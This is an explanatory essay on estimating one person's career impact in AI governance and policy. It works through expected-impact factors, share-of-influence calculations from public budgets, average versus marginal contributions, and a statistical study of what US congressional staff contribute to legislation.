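# Estimating One Person's Career Impact on AI Governance and Policy

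## What an estimate of career impact measures

An estimate of career impact is an attempt to work out how much good or harm will follow from one person's choice of work. In AI governance, which covers the laws, standards and agreements that shape how companies and governments develop and use AI, such estimates usually start from a choice between jobs. Suppose a graduate with some knowledge of machine learning has two offers. One is a junior post in the office of a member of the US Congress, where she would answer constituents' letters, sit in on meetings and gradually take on work on technology bills. The other is a research job at a Washington think tank, writing reports on how the government should test advanced AI models. Which job would do more for AI policy depends on things nobody can observe when she chooses: whether she will ever hold an influential post, whether Congress will be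 ready to act when she does, what the runner-up for the job would have done in her place, and whether the laws she helps to pass will turn out well.

### Who makes the estimates

Much of the published work comes from 80,000 Hours, a British nonprofit that advises people on doing good through their careers. It ranks career paths and counsels people one to one, so it needs some view of what a typical entrant will achieve. It has also used such estimates to evaluate itself. In *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014), it counted 107 cases in which someone had shifted their career plans by 20 per cent or more for reasons plausibly due to the organisation, then asked whether the value of those changes justified everything it had spent. Valuing the changes is harder than counting them, because someone who changes their plans may not go on to change any policy.

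Funders face a similar problem with larger sums. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has judged grants to career advisers and fellowship programmes, across several causes, by how many high-impact career moves they could bring about relative to their cost. It is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours, as 80,000 Hours discloses in *AI policy and strategy research*, so the adviser and the funder are not independent. The Horizon Fellowship places specialists in AI and other emerging technologies in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for up to two years, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). A job listing at Rutgers puts the salaries at $78,000 to more than $190,000 a year. Anyone paying for such a scheme has to estimate, at least roughly, what one more person in a Senate committee's office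 is worth.

The graduate needs less from an estimate than either of them, because she only has to rank two options, whereas a funder needs a figure to compare with cost. But she has only one career, so she can't rely on the average outcome the way a funder supporting a hundred fellows can.

### Where the United States makes AI policy

Congress passes federal laws and sets a federal budget of about $6 trillion a year. Personal staff work for a single senator or representative on whatever issues reach the office, while committee staff specialise in their committee's subject and do more of the drafting. Because bills must pass through a committee, committee staff often have more direct influence. *The US AI policy landscape*, from 80,000 Hours, gives the rule of thumb that, all else equal, Senate offices matter more than House offices, committees more than personal offices, and the majority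 party more than the minority. The graduate's offer ranks low by this rule, although a strong performer can sometimes go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years.

The Executive Office of the President, usually called the White House, has only about 2,000 staff, but they help direct an executive branch of roughly three million people. With help from bodies such as the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council, the president can issue executive orders within days, propose the budget and set priorities for the agencies, but cannot make statutes. Agencies turn laws and orders into working rules. The Commerce Department is the most obviously relevant to AI, because its Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of advanced chips and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates AI models. Political appointees lead the agencies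 and usually leave with the administration, while career civil servants stay.

States often move faster than Congress and with smaller staffs, so one capable hire can make a big difference. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish their plans for limiting catastrophic risks, and New York's RAISE Act also sets transparency rules for them. Congress can override such laws. Think tanks and advocacy groups have no formal powers, but they supply ideas, pressure and, quite often, people. For example, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, began work on AI export controls and related questions in 2019, when few policymakers were thinking about AI, and its founding director later became an adviser to the president. 80,000 Hours presents that case as a model, but also reports several experts' warning that much AI governance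 research may prove useless.

In the European Union, the Commission proposes laws such as the AI Act, and the Parliament and the member states' governments amend and adopt them. In the United Kingdom, ministers and civil servants make most AI policy, with advice from outside bodies such as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks.

### Influence, impact and the counterfactual

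Influence is the change a person causes in the probability or content of a policy decision, whether or not the decision is good. A staffer who raises the chance that a testing requirement enters a bill from 40 to 42 per cent has an influence of two percentage points. Impact is the good or harm that follows from that influence. An official who pushes through a bad law therefore has great influence but a negative impact.

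An estimate of impact also depends on what counts as good. In *What is social impact?*, 80,000 Hours tentatively settles on the wellbeing of everyone affected, counted impartially and over the long term. Someone who cares mainly about civil liberties or national security can substitute another measure without changing the rest of the estimate.

Influence and impact are both differences from a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the person had not taken the job or not acted. 80,000 Hours, in *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, gives the example of a bystander who pushes paramedics aside at an accident and revives the casualty, but injures the casualty's spine. The paramedics would have achieved a full recovery, so compared with the counterfactual, the bystander saved no life and caused a spinal injury. The graduate has to consider two counterfactuals: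 what the next-best candidate would have done in the same job, and what she herself would have done in the job she turned down, which Probably Good, in *Counterfactual impact* (2023), treats as opportunity cost. Estimating her impact in both jobs and subtracting one from the other accounts for her own alternative, but the next-best candidate has to be accounted for separately.

She cannot know how either career will go, but she can compare their expected impact, which is the average of a choice's possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Expected impact is an ex ante quantity, meaning it is predicted beforehand. The ex post impact is what observers find afterwards, and it can differ greatly from the prediction even if nobody made a mistake. In *Working in US AI policy* (2019), 80,000 Hours expected the median person in the field to have little social impact, but recommended the path because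 a few people might have a very large one. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it makes the recommendation hard to test, because we would see a string of uneventful careers whether the estimate was right or much too high.

### Five factors

The pieces of the graduate's problem fit into a single product:

Expected impact = A × W × C × R × V

- A is the chance that she holds an influential position when it counts.
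- W is the chance that a policy window opens, that is, a short period in which policymakers can act on an issue they could not act on before.
- C is the change in the probability of the outcome that the holder of that position can cause.
- R is the fraction of that change left after allowing for what a replacement would have done.
- V is the value of the outcome, which may be negative.

Multiplying the first four gives her expected influence, net of the replacement's, and V converts that influence into impact. R is normally between zero and one, but it falls below zero if the replacement would have done better, as the paramedics would have. Most of these factors correspond to conditions that 80,000 Hours listed in 2019 for an outsized impact. A person must be in the right place (A) at the right time (W), with the foresight and expertise to take the right action (C and V). The problem must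 also be "solvable, but not too solvable", because nobody can change the outcome of a hopeless problem, and others will solve an easy one without her.

To illustrate the product with invented numbers, suppose the outcome is a law requiring tests of advanced AI models, which would prevent harm worth $1 billion. For the congressional job, A is 10 per cent, because 80,000 Hours assumed in one of its 2019 calculations that a typical entrant had that chance of reaching a senior role. At the think tank, she would perhaps be more likely to become a recognised expert and harder to replace, but as an outsider she would have less influence on the decision.

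| Factor | Congressional office | Think tank |
|---|---|---|
| A, influential position | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| W, window opens | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C, change in probability | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| R, left after replacement | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| V, value of the law | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Expected impact | $300,000 | $240,000 |

Congress comes out slightly ahead. But if a think-tank expert can shift the probability by one percentage point rather than half a point, the second figure becomes $480,000 and the order reverses. Probably no one could tell those two values of C apart in advance.

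Now suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the law backfires and does $1 billion of harm. V falls to $400 million (0.7 × $1 billion − 0.3 × $1 billion), and the two estimates fall to $120,000 and $96,000. Their order does not change, because W and V are the same for both jobs and cancel out. A person choosing between two routes to the same law can ignore the size of V if she is confident that it is positive. If it is negative, the job that looked better is the worse one. A funder choosing between AI policy fellowships and an unrelated charity cannot ignore the size of V.

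### When the factors move together

The table multiplies averages, which is correct only if the factors are independent. For two factors, the average of A × W equals the average of A times the average of W plus their covariance, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. In politics, factors often move together, since a window may open mainly for people who are already in position.

The graduate's party might be equally likely to win or lose the next election. If it wins, her chance of holding an influential post is 18 per cent and the chance of a window is 50 per cent. If it loses, the chances are 2 and 10 per cent. The averages are 10 and 30 per cent, as in the table, and their product is 3 per cent. But the true chance of having both a post and a window is the average of 9 per cent and 0.2 per cent, or 4.6 per cent. If the window were instead more likely under the other party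 (10 per cent if hers wins, 50 if it loses), the averages would be the same but the true chance would be 1.4 per cent. The averages alone can't show which of these two answers is right, even though they differ by a factor of more than three.

Other pairs of factors can lower the product. A crisis that opens a window also attracts many other people trying to shape the response, so C may be smallest when W is largest. The most powerful posts attract the strongest runners-up, which lowers R. Estimating each factor on the assumption that the earlier ones have come true partly solves the problem. In the first version of the example, W becomes 46 per cent, the chance of a window given that she has the post, and 0.10 × 0.46 gives the right answer.

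The same caution applies to large ratios between careers. The 80,000 Hours article *Why some of your career options probably have 100x the impact* multiplies three factors: the problem, the person's opportunity to contribute, and personal fit (how well the person would do in the role compared with others). It reasons that a path ten times better on each factor would be a thousand times better overall, but concedes that such a path is often unavailable because someone who moves to a more important problem may be less sure of being good at the work. 80,000 Hours judges decisions by expected value, but it thinks rules of thumb and intuition often lead to better decisions by that standard than explicit calculation does.

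### How the advice has changed

Miles Brundage, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, wrote one of the early guides, *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, and discussed it on 80,000 Hours' podcast in June 2017. In it, he estimated that under 10 per cent of AI policy work dealt with highly capable future systems. He leaned towards research over advocacy because there were few good proposals to advocate. Nobody knew which institutions would make the important decisions, so he told people who preferred government to build career capital (skills, contacts and credentials that raise later influence) and keep moving towards the most influential position they could get. In the terms above, he was advising them to raise A and wait for W.

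The 2019 guide divided the federal budget among officials to suggest how much each might oversee. It also argued that if 20 senior posts needed people versed in advanced AI, and one entrant in ten reached such a post, about 200 people should start on this career path. It nevertheless preferred a policy job at a leading AI company to an equally senior one in Washington. By August 2024, 80,000 Hours had put AI governance and policy at the top of its list of career paths, above technical safety research. *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* cited a growing number of jobs, governments more willing to act and industry resistance to regulation. These are reasons to think that W and C had risen, but they rest on the judgement of people in the field and on the visible growth in activity. 80,000 Hours did not claim to have measured what earlier entrants had achieved.

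In 2025 the organisation narrowed its main focus to helping the world through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Its advice now gives more weight to timing. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), its cofounder Benjamin Todd described scenarios ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and argued that a new graduate and a senior official should plan around different ones.

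80,000 Hours' current review of government work, *AI policy in the US government*, gives a more optimistic view of junior roles than the 2019 argument about senior posts might suggest. It says that "even people in relatively junior roles can make a big difference", because decision-makers defer to agency experts and congressional staff, and that getting the details of a rule right is often harder than having the idea. If so, C can be sizeable long before a person reaches a senior post. The claim cannot cover every junior role, however, because a junior person needs to be close to someone who is making a decision. The same review advises most people against a low-level civil service job as a first step, because promotion takes so long, and 80,000 Hours elsewhere tells congressional interns to expect to spend much of their time answering phones.

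80,000 Hours also lists a higher risk of accidental harm than in most other governance careers, and tells applicants that they may never find out whether a policy they helped enact did any good. Its example is the opioid epidemic. Congress passed major laws on it in 2016 and 2018, with broad public support, but deaths kept rising through 2022, partly because the laws dealt mainly with prescriptions while illegally made fentanyl was driving the increase. The staff who drafted those laws may have had a lot of influence, but their impact would still be hard to determine.

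## Dividing government influence among the people who hold it

C, the change in probability that one person can cause, is among the hardest of the five factors to observe. A staffer may know that she argued for a clause and that it survived, but she rarely knows whether it would have survived without her. A government's budget and number of employees, however, are public. A share-of-influence estimate starts from these totals and divides the government's whole influence, often measured by its budget, among the people who supposedly hold it.

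Such estimates have affected what people chose to work on. Niel Bowerman wrote that he and his colleagues at Oxford did policy work partly because rich countries' governments control budgets of around a trillion dollars a year, so shifting a small portion could send a great deal of money to effective causes. He referred readers to an estimate by Paul Christiano, a computer scientist later known for AI safety research, for the details.

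### An Oxford graduate in British politics

Christiano (2014), in *An estimate of the expected influence of becoming a politician*, asked how much public money an Oxford graduate in philosophy, politics and economics (PPE) could expect to direct by seeking elected office in the United Kingdom. He made the estimate for 80,000 Hours, which was advising a student on that course. The calculation is a single product:

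1/6 × 1/50 × 1/8 × 1/2 × £720 billion = £150 million

| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| PPE graduates' share of the influence of MPs and ministers | 1/6 | Counts of politicians' degrees |
| One committed graduate's share of her class's influence | 1/50 | Class size, plus conversations with students |
| MPs' and ministers' share of influence on policy | 1/8 | Judgement |
| Share of spending that policy determines | 1/2 | Judgement |
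| UK public spending in 2013 | £720 billion | Published figure |

The first factor is based on data, but the data allow a wide range. 80,000 Hours' *How hard is it to become Prime Minister of the United Kingdom?* counted some 35 PPE graduates in the House of Commons of 2010, about 5 per cent of its 650 members. Christiano found that they made up 20 to 25 per cent of the cabinet and shadow cabinet. He did not know how influence divides between ordinary MPs and ministers, so he used about 15 per cent, which he rounded to a sixth. The answer would be £45 million at 5 per cent and £225 million at 25 per cent.

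The 1/50 figure is based partly on data. Each class has about 200 British students, and Christiano estimated from talking to some of them that between a fifth and a third were committed to a political career. On that estimate, 40 to 67 people share the class's influence.

The 1/8 is the product of three guesses of one half. Christiano gave half of all influence to the electorate, half of the remainder to party politics as opposed to officials and regulators, and half of party politics to MPs and people on the same career track. In his summary he attributes this fraction to a survey of political science, but he later writes that brief searches turned up no credible work on the question and that he relied on a few political memoirs, the news and a textbook. He chose a fourth factor of one half, for the gap between policy and what departments actually do, by intuition. If all four factors were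 one third, the answer would fall to about £30 million, and if they were two-thirds, it would rise to about £470 million.

The influence that one class exercises over its members' whole working lives can be compared with a single year's budget if politics is in a steady state. If PPE graduates always hold a sixth of the influence of MPs and ministers, and 40 classes are active at any time, each class holds a fortieth of that sixth in any one year. Over 40 years, this adds up to a sixth of one year's total. The result is the same for any career length, as long as the number of active classes equals the number of years in a career. The £150 million is therefore a lifetime figure, equal to less than £4 million a year over a 40-year career. This method overstates a new graduate's influence if later classes have less influence than earlier ones, and Christiano expected the share of PPE graduates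 to decline.

Christiano then reduced the total, because a politician cannot direct influence the way a donor directs a donation. He multiplied it by a factor between 1/4 and 1 to account for the bargaining needed to pursue aims that few colleagues share, and by another between 1/5 and 1/2 because politicians shift norms and precedents slowly and indirectly. This leaves between 1/20 and 1/2 of the original figure, or £7.5 million to £75 million. A graduate's place in this range depends on how unusual and specific their goals are, so someone who wants one particular rule on AI testing belongs near the bottom. He added a margin of error of "at least an order of magnitude or so", and expected further research to lower the estimate rather than raise it.

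The product leaves out precedent and party discipline, although both constrain MPs. *Reasoning about influence in politics* (80,000 Hours, 2014) argues that the effects of each roughly cancel. If precedent lets each government move the law only slightly, it also ties later governments to whatever this one does. Similarly, an MP who can hardly depart from the party line moves many votes if she manages to shift it. On this argument the naive answer is about right, and each of 100 politicians with one vote has about 1 per cent of their joint influence. Pressure from voters or lobbyists does not cancel, since it transfers influence to people outside the group. 80,000 Hours called these preliminary notes. The argument also applies only to a politician's total influence, much of which may come years later or in fields she never worked in. That is little use to someone who wants an AI law in the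 next few years.

### Officials' shares of the same budget

A British civil servant applied the method to officials when answering an online question about whether a civil service career does more good than donating £30,000 a year. The government spent about £850 billion in 2018/19. If political decisions already fix 99 per cent of that, £8.5 billion is open to influence, or £340,000 for each of about 25,000 policy staff. The civil servant also estimated that the roughly 200 Treasury officials who oversee departments' spending are each responsible for £3.4 billion, of which £34 million is open to influence.

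There is a slip in the Treasury figure. £850 billion divided by 200 is £4.25 billion, and 1 per cent of that is £42.5 million. (The published numbers would be right for 250 officials.)

A more serious problem is that the two results count the same money twice. Giving 25,000 policy staff £340,000 each uses up the £8.5 billion, and so does giving the 200 Treasury officials among them £42.5 million each, which leaves nothing for the other 24,800. If the Treasury officials hold half, each of them has about £21 million and each of the others has about £171,000. To choose between these splits, we would need to know how influence divides between the Treasury and other departments, which dividing by headcount doesn't show. The civil servant also doubted that shares were equal, and guessed that only a small minority of policy staff have a large impact.

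80,000 Hours' *Policy-oriented government jobs* divides the whole £802 billion government budget by all 419,400 civil servants to get £2 million each, by the 145,320 at graduate-entry level or above to get £6 million, and by the 5,100 in the senior civil service to get £157 million. These ratios of budget to staff are correct, but they cannot all be estimates of influence, because each assigns the entire budget to a different group and leaves nothing for ministers. Rather than treat the ratios directly as influence, 80,000 Hours guessed, from rough impressions, that a talented civil servant could improve how well budgets are spent by 1 to 10 per cent. Applied to £6 million, that is worth £60,000 to £600,000 a year.

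The published estimates also disagree about how much is open to influence. Christiano's halves leave officials, regulators and international bodies with at least a quarter of the influence on policy, and so with at least an eighth of the influence on spending. The civil servant left only 1 per cent of spending open to influence. Part of the gap may come from what counts as settled. If earlier officials settled most of the other 99 per cent, today's officials are settling future budgets in the same way, and by the argument about precedent that money should be added back to their share. It should not be added back if voters and ministers settled it. Neither estimate separates what officials settled from what voters and ministers settled.

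### Reports of staff who moved budgets

80,000 Hours' *Congressional staffing* draws on cases reported by interviewees, who described several occasions when a single staffer on an appropriations committee, which decides agencies' funding, had raised or cut an agency's budget by about $100 million or more. A senior government employee thought that adding $100 million to an excellent government programme was worth about as much as moving $50 million to similarly promising programmes outside government.

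From this, 80,000 Hours concluded that a staffer on a relevant committee might do as much good as someone who moves tens of millions of dollars to the best programmes in a field. It guessed that committee staff could influence more money than foundation grantmakers, who handle up to $10–20 million a year, or quantitative traders, who at best could earn and donate around $10 million a year.

The review is based on conversations with a current staffer, a former intern and two senior federal employees, one of them a former staffer. The conversion to $50 million is one person's opinion, and the figure for grantmakers also comes from a single interview. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that there was little evidence on staff's role in legislation, and that more evidence could change its conclusions. Statistical studies of staff and their offices could provide one check.

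Even if every story is accurate, the comparison needs adjusting because the $100 million is the size of one event, whereas the figures for grantmakers and traders are annual. A staffer who achieves such a change once every five years moves an average of $20 million a year, or $10 million after the conversion, which puts her level with the most successful traders. She also needs a committee to agree, so part of the credit belongs to other people.

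These stories are also a biased sample, because people remember the year they moved $100 million and tell interviewers about it. If one appropriations staffer in twenty did so once in a ten-year career, the average would be $500,000 per staffer per year. We don't know whether one in twenty is too high or too low, because the interviews don't include a count of the staffers who had no such success. The same problem applies to the story in 80,000 Hours' civil service review of a Treasury official who steered £250 million during a spending review while ministers were looking only at larger sums.

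### Average shares and marginal differences

A share is the average influence of the people in a group. Someone deciding whether to join needs to know the marginal influence, which is how much the outcome changes when one more person joins.

The difference between average and marginal contributions came up in the discussion of *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, an online post with a spreadsheet for estimating one researcher's contribution. The spreadsheet gave the whole field a 10 per cent chance of averting a disaster in the scenarios where its work mattered, and divided that by the expected number of researchers. A commenter objected that 500 people would surely have more than half the chance of 1,000, so one more person adds less than the average. The author agreed and added a correction. To see how large such a correction might be, suppose that 1,000 people have a 10 per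 cent chance of success, that 500 would have 7 per cent, and that each doubling adds the same three points. The average contribution is then 0.01 percentage points, while the marginal contribution is 3 / (1,000 × ln 2), or about 0.0043 points, less than half as much.

Another commenter replied that nobody knows the shape of this curve, and that returns might rise in places. This happens in legislatures when a bill is one vote short of a majority, because the next vote passes it and further votes add nothing. In its notes on politicians, 80,000 Hours accepts that parties face increasing returns near a majority, but it assumes diminishing returns by default for particular policies, since the first people with a given aim can use the best openings. If that holds for AI policy, the hundredth specialist in Congress will add less than the tenth did.

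The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) rejected the "share-of-the-total" view in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*. On this view, each participant in a joint effort counts as producing a fixed fraction of the result. Philosophy Now retells one of his cases. Four people can save 100 lives if they all take part, and nobody else can help. One of the four could instead go elsewhere and save 50 lives alone. She should stay, because if she leaves, 100 people die and only 50 are saved. The share-of-the-total view wrongly suggests that she should leave, because her share of the joint rescue is only 25 lives.

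Counting the difference each person makes gives the right answer here, but the differences sum to more than the number of lives saved. Each of the four rescuers makes a difference of 100 lives, for a total of 400, when only 100 people were in danger. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, prefers the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that always sums to the correct total. A person's Shapley value is the average of what they add over every order in which the participants could join. For the four rescuers it is 25 lives each, the same as an equal share. This is a sensible way for a funder to divide credit among grantees without paying for the same result four times, but a rescuer deciding whether to leave still has to ask what will happen if she does.

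A person's share therefore equals their marginal influence only when the outcome changes in proportion to the number of people working on it. When it doesn't, requiring shares to sum to one still helps prevent the kind of double counting in the Treasury case.

### Why money is a poor unit for AI rules

Budgets are a reasonable unit for someone who wants to move public spending, but much of AI policy consists of duties on companies, which cost the government very little. For example, the Chip Security Act would make exporters build security mechanisms into the supply chain for advanced AI chips, potentially including on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers, as part of the controls that keep such chips from foreign adversaries. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to add work for the equivalent of ten full-time employees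 at the Bureau of Industry and Security and to cost $12 million between 2026 and 2031.

On a budget measure, a staffer who raised the Chip Security Act's chance of passing by ten percentage points would have influenced $1.2 million. The appropriations staffer with a $100 million change would look more than 80 times as influential. The measure is no better for comparing export-control bills with each other. CBO estimates that H.R. 7003 would cost $45 million over the same years, for up to 25 experts and a set of reports. That is almost four times the cost of the Chip Security Act, but the difference doesn't show which bill would do more to control where chips go.

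Companies' costs would be a better guide to the size of a rule, but official estimates leave out many of them. CBO does not count the security mechanisms as a mandate on exporters that already need a licence, because the law on mandates excludes licence conditions. A liability rule could change how a company tests its models, because the company wants to avoid being sued, even if the rule costs the Treasury nothing. The reporting duties in California's SB 53 also fall mainly on developers.

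Christiano saw this limit. He counted money "largely because it is so much easier to treat quantitatively", and noted that an estimate for regulation would need a different total, such as how far rules can redirect private activity. A newer review, 80,000 Hours' *US electoral politics*, mentions the size of the federal budget but relies mostly on examples of particular legislators. One example is Scott Wiener, a California state senator in a safe Democratic seat who wrote the AI safety bill SB 1047. 80,000 Hours thinks a different Democrat in the seat would probably have had other priorities. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024, so in that case Wiener changed the probability of a law without moving any money or getting the law enacted.

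### Counting in percentage points

We defined influence earlier as a change in probability, so the natural unit is one percentage point of probability that a given AI law passes. The share-of-influence method still applies, but it divides the number of points by which a group of people jointly change a bill's chances, rather than a budget.

Suppose a bill on AI testing has a 12 per cent chance of passing, but would have a 4 per cent chance if the 40 people who matter most on its side did nothing. (All these numbers are invented.) Together they add eight percentage points, or 0.2 each if divided equally. If the lead committee staffer contributes a quarter of the total, her share is two points and the other 39 people average about 0.15. Two points was also the value of C for an influential congressional post in the comparison of the two job offers. That now looks like a figure for the person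 leading on a bill. If the law is worth $1 billion, her two points are worth $20 million and an equal share $2 million, before allowing for what a replacement would have done.

Research on lobbying offers a check on guesses about how much one person changed a policy's chance of becoming law. *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2015) modelled firms' spending on 538 energy policies that came before Congress in 2007 and 2008. On average, lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by 0.05 percentage points, partly because supporters and opponents offset each other. Kang estimated that one group lobbying without rivals would have to spend at least $3 million to move that chance by 1.2 points, which implies at least $5 million for two points. Firms still earned average returns of 137 to 152 per cent because the policies were worth so much to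 them. The lead staffer may well achieve more than her salary would buy in outside lobbying, since staff have daily access that lobbyists must pay for, but crediting one person with 10 or 20 points would require strong evidence.

Many organisations lobbying at once can have a larger effect on a single bill. emLab's *The social cost of political lobbying around climate policy* describes a study of the Waxman–Markey bill, which would have set up a national market in carbon emissions and failed in 2010. The researchers used lobbying records and market prices to infer which firms expected to gain or lose from the bill, and how effectively each side lobbied. They found that lobbying as a whole lowered the bill's chance of enactment by 13 points, from 55 to 42 per cent according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*. They estimated the expected social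 cost at $60 billion, which implies that the law would have been worth about $460 billion, or about $4.6 billion per point. A reader who thinks the law would have been worth half as much can halve the $60 billion without changing the 13 points. Budget figures can't be adjusted this way, because they combine the size of a person's influence with the value of what it achieved.

Any estimate in percentage points needs a starting probability, and published counts of AI laws give different ones. *The State of State AI* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2025) tracked 210 state bills in 2025 that could affect private AI developers and deployers. Legislatures passed 20 of them, or about 9 per cent, and some of those were still waiting for a governor's decision. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* uses a broader definition and reports more than 600 bills in 2024, with nearly 100 enacted,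 or roughly 16 per cent. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts 159 state AI laws enacted in 2025, about eight times the Future of Privacy Forum's figure for the same year.

How much the same work raises a bill's chance of passing depends on what that chance was to begin with. If a staffer's efforts multiply the odds of passage by 1.2, a bill with a 9 per cent chance gains 1.6 percentage points, one with a 16 per cent chance gains 2.6 and one with a 50 per cent chance gains 4.5.

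Averages over hundreds of bills are also a poor guide to one bill near the end of the process. After California's legislature passed SB 1047, commenters in the online discussion *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto* debated whether to trust the base rate for vetoes, about 15 per cent, or a prediction market near 50 per cent. The final forecast on Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047 be enacted before October 1, 2024* (2024) was a 1 per cent chance of enactment, but the governor had already vetoed the bill by then. Because a bill's chances change during the process, a claim that someone added five percentage points to SB 1047's chances means little without a date.

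Whether a bill passes is also too coarse a measure of impact for people who work on its text. A provision can survive even if its bill fails, so Kang followed each policy separately. The American Energy Act of 2008 failed, for example, but Congress later put its solar tax credit into the bailout of the financial industry. Similarly, Brennen reports that Connecticut's legislature adopted whistleblower protections from the frontier-model laws in California and New York but left out their requirements for risk assessments and incident reports.

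An estimate can treat each provision of a bill as a separate outcome. Suppose a bill has a 50 per cent chance of passing and, if it passes, a 20 per cent chance of containing an audit requirement. Audits then have a 10 per cent chance of becoming law. A staffer raises the chance that the bill will contain the requirement from 20 to 30 per cent, but the fight over audits lowers the bill's chance of passing to 48 per cent. Audits now have a 14.4 per cent chance of becoming law (0.48 × 0.30), a gain of 4.4 percentage points, while everything else in the bill has lost two. Whether she did well depends on how much the audits are worth compared with the rest of the bill.

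Estimating the influence of officials who write rules requires an even more specific outcome. The Chip Security Act would leave much of the choice among audits, attestations and trackers to the Bureau of Industry and Security. An official there might have no influence on whether the bill passes but a great deal on whether chips carry location trackers, so the estimate would count points of influence over the content of the final rule.

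## What studies of staff and officials have found

Congressional staff write most of the bills that members introduce, but the bills don't carry their names. An outsider therefore can't tell whether to credit a productive office's work to the member or the staff, and political scientists have disagreed about this for decades. Some treat staff as extensions of the politician who hires, directs and can dismiss them. Others argue that members have so little time that their aides make many of the decisions. Estimating C, the change in probability that one person can cause, requires taking a side in this dispute. If staff only carry out instructions, C is close to zero for nearly every staff job, and the graduate with an offer from a congressional office should value the job mainly as a step towards something else.

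*Puppetmasters or Pawns?* (Kao and Ji, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure what staff contribute. Kao and Ji matched payroll records from the US House of Representatives for 2016 to 2022 with the bills each office produced. The records cover about 15,000 personal staff, of whom roughly 2,800 moved from one member's office to another.

### How the mover design works

A mover design is a statistical method that infers what individuals contribute from changes in an office's output when people join or leave it. Suppose a legislative assistant leaves office A for office B. A's output falls from 20 bills a quarter to 18, and B's rises from 12 to 14. If nothing else changed, she adds about two bills a quarter in either office. A single move is weak evidence, because A might have slowed down for some other reason. With thousands of moves among overlapping groups of people, the effects of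 other causes partly cancel out.

Economists developed the method for wages, where the records show each worker's own pay. Congress records only the output of the whole office, so Kao and Ji adapted the method to teams. In words, their equation is:

Office's bills in a quarter = the sum of the contributions of everyone then on its staff + the office's own contribution + the effect of that quarter + chance

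The office's own contribution covers the member and anything else that stays the same throughout, such as a committee chair held for the whole period. The quarter's effect covers whatever raises or lowers output in every office at once. A regression then finds the set of contributions that best fits the bills all the offices produced.

The method gives wrong estimates if people change jobs for reasons connected with output. An office that was already writing more bills each quarter might attract better staff, who would then get credit for a rise that began before they arrived. To check for this, Kao and Ji estimated everyone's contribution from the odd-numbered quarters and examined moves in the even-numbered ones. They found no trend in output before a staffer arrived and a jump in the quarter when she did. For bills produced, the contributions estimated from the other quarters were enough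 to detect when people had moved.

These checks make slow changes an unlikely explanation, but they can't rule out that a member decided to legislate more and hired someone for that purpose in the same quarter. Kao and Ji tried to address this by isolating moves with outside causes. For example, when a member loses an election, staff often find work with another member from the same state. From these moves, they estimated that staff account for 85.5 per cent of the gap between high- and low-output offices, but the margin of error was so large that they use the figure only as a sign that their main estimates are not too high.

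### The staff share of the gap between offices

For their main results, Kao and Ji split offices at the median output and estimate how much of the difference in average output between the two groups comes from their staffs. They estimate staff contributions in three ways. The basic regression gives the best-known figures. An event study tracks output before and after each staffer's first move, so it compares the office she left with the one she joined rather than high- and low-output offices. A Bayesian model assumes that staff contributions follow a common distribution, which makes estimates for people with short records less erratic.

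| Output | Basic regression | Event study | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills introduced | 49% | about 40% | 37% |
| Bills leaving committee | 20–25% | 40–50% | 44% |
| Bills passing the House | 20–25% | 40–50% | 44% |
| Bills becoming law | about 40% | 40–50% | 53% |

The first column suggests that personal staff matter most when an office writes a bill, less while the bill is in committee or on the floor, and more again at the end. Kao and Ji find this plausible because committees have their own staff and party leaders organise floor votes, while personal staff may be needed again for negotiations with the Senate and the White House. But the other two columns do not show this dip, and the estimates behind it are imprecise. One of the two figures in the 20–25 per cent range has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 3 to 42 per cent. The figure for bills introduced is much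 more precise, with an interval from 42 to 59 per cent.

The 49 per cent figure is the staff's share of the gap in output between high-output and low-output offices, not their share of all bills. Suppose an average high-output office produces 24 bills a quarter, 10 of them because of its staff, and an average low-output office produces eight, two of them because of its staff. Staff then account for eight of the 16 bills in the gap, or 50 per cent. If the low-output office had equally good staff, it would produce 16 bills, and staff would account for none of the remaining gap, although they would still account for 10 bills in each office. The 49 per cent figure therefore does not mean that staff are responsible for half of what Congress does, or that an office without staff would produce half as many bills. It is also not the probability that a particular bill will pass.

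Kao and Ji credit an office with every bill that its member originally co-sponsored, meaning that the member had signed on by the time the bill was introduced. The average office had 16.3 of these a quarter, or about 28,000 a year across 435 offices, but Kao and Ji put the output of Congress as a whole at just over 10,000 bills a year. The average bill must therefore be credited to nearly three offices, some of which probably wrote little of it. An aide who is good at getting her boss's name onto colleagues' bills could look as productive as one who drafts them.

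Some of the gap also reflects offices' priorities. A member who puts most of the budget into helping constituents will produce fewer bills, however able the staff, because that help doesn't add to the office's bill count. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Experienced members of Congress and larger staffs improve constituent services* (2026) describes research, based on more than 400 requests for government records, which found that larger staffs improved this help.

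### From a team's share to one person's contribution

The average House office in Kao and Ji's data had about 13 staff, and the staff share is their combined contribution. The basic regression tracks only staff who changed offices, about five per team, and counts everyone else's work as part of the office's contribution, so it probably understates the staff share. When Kao and Ji included all staff in the Bayesian model, the staff share for bills introduced rose from 37 to 63 per cent. Divided equally among 13 people, that would be about 5 per cent of the gap each.

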